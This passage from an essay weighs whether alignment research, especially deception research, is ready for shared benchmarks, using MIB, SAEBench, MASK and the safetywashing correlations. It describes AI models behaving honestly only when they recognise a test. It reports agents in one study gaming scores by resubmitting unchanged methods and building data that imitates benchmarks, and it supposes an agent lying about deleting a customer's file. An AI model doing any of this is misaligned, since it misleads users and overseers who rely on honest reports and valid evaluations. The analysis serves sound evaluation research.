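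Comparison is the weakest of the three conditions. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often judged new methods by ad hoc evaluations. Researchers did share examples, though. One of the most popular is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Researchers look for the *circuit*, the part of the network that produces this answer. To test a proposed circuit, they keep its activity unchanged and replace the activity in the rest of the network with what the network would have computed for a different sentence. If the model still produces "Mary", the circuit probably performs most of the computation behind that answer.

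Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every part replaced. The circuit's *faithfulness* is then

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

A faithfulness score (f) of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full network does. Some researchers had been using faithfulness to find the parts that help the model answer correctly, and others to find every part that affects the answer, including those that push it towards "John". Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two measures across circuits of many sizes. One is the average of f, where higher is better, and the other is the average distance between f and 1, where lower is better.

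Suppose one method finds circuits with an f of 1.2, which is possible if the circuits leave out the parts that push towards "John", and another finds circuits with an f of 0.9. The first method scores better on the first measure because its f is higher, but the second scores better on the second measure because its f is 0.1 away from 1 instead of 0.2. Before MIB, each method's developers could have claimed that theirs was more faithful. This supports Sim's view that people who build a test find out what they have been disagreeing about.

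SAEBench addresses a similar complaint. Most researchers had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct a network's activity from a few dictionary entries. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could do this perfectly with one entry at a time and still explain nothing. They had no ideal replacement for this test, so they used eight measures. The Matryoshka design had scored slightly worse than its rivals on the older measures but was much better at keeping separate concepts apart.

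Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard, so it counts as a benchmark in Sim's sense. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, found that two of its measures are unfit for use. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. One of them averaged 0.094 over five runs on the same autoencoder, but two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, since researchers usually need to compare similar autoencoders. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which SAEBench was supposed to improve on.

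Researchers who chose a design by its SAEBench score may therefore have relied on noise for a year, which is a drawback of adopting a benchmark early. But Chanin could find the faults because the measures were public and many people used them. He also found a way to improve them, since the most reliable measure used 113 datasets and an older version had used five. If every laboratory had kept its own measure, the same faults might have lasted much longer.

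### Tests for deception

Researchers who study deception also have shared tests to choose from. MASK, a public benchmark from 2025, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses several deception benchmarks as well as Petri, an open-source tool that audits a model through simulated conversations. There are also enough ways of reducing deception to make comparing them worthwhile.

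A tradition of comparison is harder to find in alignment research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) reports that researchers commonly used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that prompt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, in experiments on deception. A model that repeats a misconception may be lying, but it may also have learned it from its training text. People who use one test for both ignorance and lying don't yet have an accepted way to validate their results.

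Suppose a company decides not to release a new model after finding in internal tests that it doesn't reliably stay within the scope its users authorise. The tests matter a great deal to that company, but other companies can't use them to find out how their own models would do. By Sim's definition these tests are not benchmarks, however good they may be, because only one developer is committed to them.

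Keeping test items secret makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data. Developers could keep this advantage and still compare models if they agreed on a procedure and let an outside body hold the items. MIB does something similar, with a public test set for quick experiments and a private one that researchers can use only by submitting their methods.

Deception research therefore meets the maturity condition, partly meets the collaboration condition and mostly fails the comparison condition. Sim's signs have no thresholds, so someone else could reasonably rate the field higher. But ranking models by honesty would require more agreement about validation than these researchers have shown.

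### The argument for waiting

Lotfi and colleagues think that benchmarks could do harm in alignment even though they worked well for AI in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In capability research, the task fixes what counts as success.
2. In alignment, people have to work out through deliberation what counts as success, and they haven't agreed.
3. A field that hasn't agreed on its goal can't check whether a benchmark tracks that goal.
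4. Researchers will try to raise the scores anyway.
5. Early benchmarks therefore speed up progress towards whichever measure catches on first.

Their examples for premise 1 are a photograph, which either contains a bird or doesn't, and the game of Go, whose rules are set before play begins. But other capability benchmarks needed more deliberation. TREC relied on human assessors to decide which documents were relevant, and speech researchers had to agree on what counted as a word. The comparison is also a bit unfair, because it sets narrow capability tasks against alignment as a whole. "Intelligence" is at least as contested as "alignment", and researchers got around that by measuring narrow tasks such as transcription. The right counterpart to transcription is a narrow alignment task, such as ignoring instructions hidden in a web page.

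Lotfi and colleagues could reply that narrow success is worth less in alignment. A program that transcribes speech is useful even if it isn't intelligent, but a model that passes many narrow safety tests may still be dangerous in a way that none of them covers. This seems right, and it is a better reason for caution than premise 1.

Premise 2 is strongest where people's values conflict. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Alexandra Chouldechova on fairness. For example, suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend, and 50 out of 100 do in group A, compared with 20 out of 100 in group B. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program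 can't equalise all three figures. More data won't settle which ones matter, so whoever designs a fairness benchmark has to decide.

Premise 3 is too strong. Interpretability researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, so they don't fully agree on what an autoencoder should find. Chanin could still reject two measures, because nobody thinks an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. He also built artificial data from 16,384 known features and found that one of the measures, at some settings, gave lower scores to autoencoders that had recovered those features better. A field can often show that a measure is wrong before it agrees on the right one, but it is much harder to show that a measure is good enough.

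Few people would dispute premise 4, but the conclusion omits that a field can also settle on a bad measure without a benchmark. Accurate reconstruction had become the usual standard for autoencoders, largely because it was easy to calculate, before SAEBench exposed its weakness. Lotfi and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that governments are starting to write evaluation methods into AI regulation, because a legal standard is much harder to revise than a habit among researchers.

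### A lie that anyone can check

The argument looks different for a specific case of deception. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's file by mistake and, when the customer asks, says it did not delete the file. The computer's log records the deletion. Everyone can agree that the answer was false, just as they can agree that a photograph shows a bird, so premise 1 fits this task as well as it fits ImageNet.

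A false statement isn't always a lie, though, since the agent may have lost track of what it did. The testers could first ask it neutrally which files it has deleted. If it lists the file and then denies the deletion to an angry customer, it has contradicted itself under pressure. MASK works roughly this way, and the test requires no theory of what alignment is.

The first difficulty for the testers is deciding which cases belong in the benchmark. Suppose the agent replies, "The file was there when I started this morning," which is true but meant to mislead. Or suppose it denies knowing a password because its employer told it to keep the password secret. The log isn't enough to determine whether these count as deception, so people would have to talk it through, as premise 2 says.

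If the benchmark includes only flat denials, developers may train their models to stop making them, and the models may learn to mislead people with true statements instead. The score would improve, but customers would be no better informed. Checkable answers make a benchmark possible, but such a benchmark covers only part of what people mean by deception. I think this supports a modest version of Lotfi and colleagues' conclusion: researchers can start measuring lies now if they call the result a score for lying and not for honesty.

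### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues measured how often a safety benchmark rewards something other than safety. They worried that a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as a safety advance. They called this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. To weight the tests, they used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

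ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. For example, if five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in capability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. In this table, a higher score always means a safer model:

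| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
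| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied were closely tied to capability. Some of the correlations were negative, which suggests that greater capability did not make models safer in every respect. The more capable models of the time appeared to be more sycophantic and to contain more information that could help someone build a weapon.

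Sometimes a small change in the formula decides what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, which for a simple case is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right. Lower is better. Suppose one model always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for both. But the second term gives them 0.09 and 0.24, so the more accurate model wins. On language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure that kept only the calibration error had one of 20.1%.

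A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Following the operator's intentions may become easier as models get more capable, and a good test would then show that. It is also rather harsh to judge QuALITY and GPQA, another set of hard questions, by this correlation, because researchers use them in experiments where a person supervises a model on questions the person can't answer alone. The model's unaided score measures capability, but the experiments test whether the supervision helps. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures what its name suggests, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

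Their figures come from models available in 2024, so the exact correlations may have changed. Some later work follows their advice to separate safety from capability. Ren later led work on MASK, which judges a model against its own stated beliefs, so a model can't score higher simply by knowing more. Chen and colleagues compare each model with itself before and after training, so the improvement can't come from using a bigger model.

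### When a model recognises the test

A model that realises somebody is testing its honesty may pass just by behaving well until the test is over. Arithmetic tests mostly don't have this problem, because a model that realises it is being tested still has to do the sums.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of test cases and always tells the truth in those. In the cases that it takes to be real, it tells the truth a share h of the time. Its score is

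S = r + (1 − r)h

A model that never recognises a test and is truthful 95% of the time scores 95% on a truthfulness benchmark. A model that recognises 80% of the tests, is always truthful in those, and is truthful in 75% of the others gets the same score, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. If neither model mistakes real conversations for tests, the second will lie to its users five times as often as the first.

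We could correct for this if we knew r, since h = (S − r)/(1 − r), but a small error in r can change h a lot. With a score of 95%, an r of 0.8 gives an h of 75%, while an r of 0.9 gives 50%. r is also hard to measure, because researchers can look for places where a model writes that it might be in a test, but the model may notice this without writing it down. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, inferring everyday behaviour from the score assumes that the test cases resemble everyday cases, and here they must also look alike to the model.

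Training makes the problem worse, because a method can raise S either by making the model more honest or by making it better at spotting tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that increased test recognition. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only as well as their way of detecting recognition.

### What researchers can do with a measurable target

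One argument for adopting shared benchmarks now is that speech recognition groups with different theories improved quickly once they accepted a common answer key. Another is that companies will keep releasing models while researchers wait, and will choose the evidence that suits them.

Chen and colleagues directly tested how far measurable targets can take alignment research. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and invented facts. For each failure, they set five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

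Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, the kind of average that SPEC uses for processors. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

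The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. In all ten cases, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's simulated conversations, the trained models did better on almost every failure. But when Chen and colleagues let agents work towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over well. This bears on the debate about readiness because it suggests that researchers can use several imperfect tests together as a guide, even where a single one would mislead them.

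For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison strongly favored the agents, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably did well by chance. Chen and colleagues also say that it isn't a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

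The result shows how useful a fast, automatic score is, perhaps more than it shows how able the agents are. People would surely have done better too if they could have tested 150 ideas. Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes the model behind the agents.

Some of the dangers of benchmarking appeared within days. The agents tended to settle on one kind of method for each failure, which they used in 98% of their attempts on sycophancy and 95% on power seeking. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

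The study can't show how to handle failures that nobody has learned to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. AI agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with serious errors that neither they nor humans notice. People would then be confident that an unsafe model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and confine their conclusion to well-characterised failures. A benchmark seems to help a great deal with these, but it may draw people away from failures that are less well understood.

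### Shared examples without a single score

Sim advises starting with a proto-benchmark and adding the measures later, which suggests an option between waiting and ranking methods now. For deception, several laboratories could collect a few dozen detailed cases, including the deleted file, the misleading true statement and the secret password. Each laboratory would run its own methods on all the cases and publish the full conversations. People who think current models can teach us little about later ones could also contribute cases and say beforehand what result would change their minds.

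Such a collection would let researchers find out whether they disagree about the models or only about the word "deception". Where they agreed on the answer, as they probably would about the deleted file, they could add a score for that kind of case and leave the others unscored. MIB and SAEBench already avoid reducing results to one number. Lotfi and colleagues might accept this arrangement, since they object to letting an unvalidated measure dominate, not to measurement itself. They also think reviewers should treat strong disagreement about a piece of work as a sign that it may be worth a closer look.

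Research would be slower if people had to read and discuss every conversation. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could not have tried hundreds of methods that way. A newcomer would also find it harder to show that her method was better than an established one. For lies that people can detect by checking a log, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits, and a scored benchmark already makes sense.

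Somebody may also turn the collection into a ranking anyway. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers, which its designers meant only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and they complain that Google DeepMind reported those scores as a measure of safety. A small collection of long, varied cases might be less prone to this, because a percentage based on 30 cases would be too imprecise to advertise.
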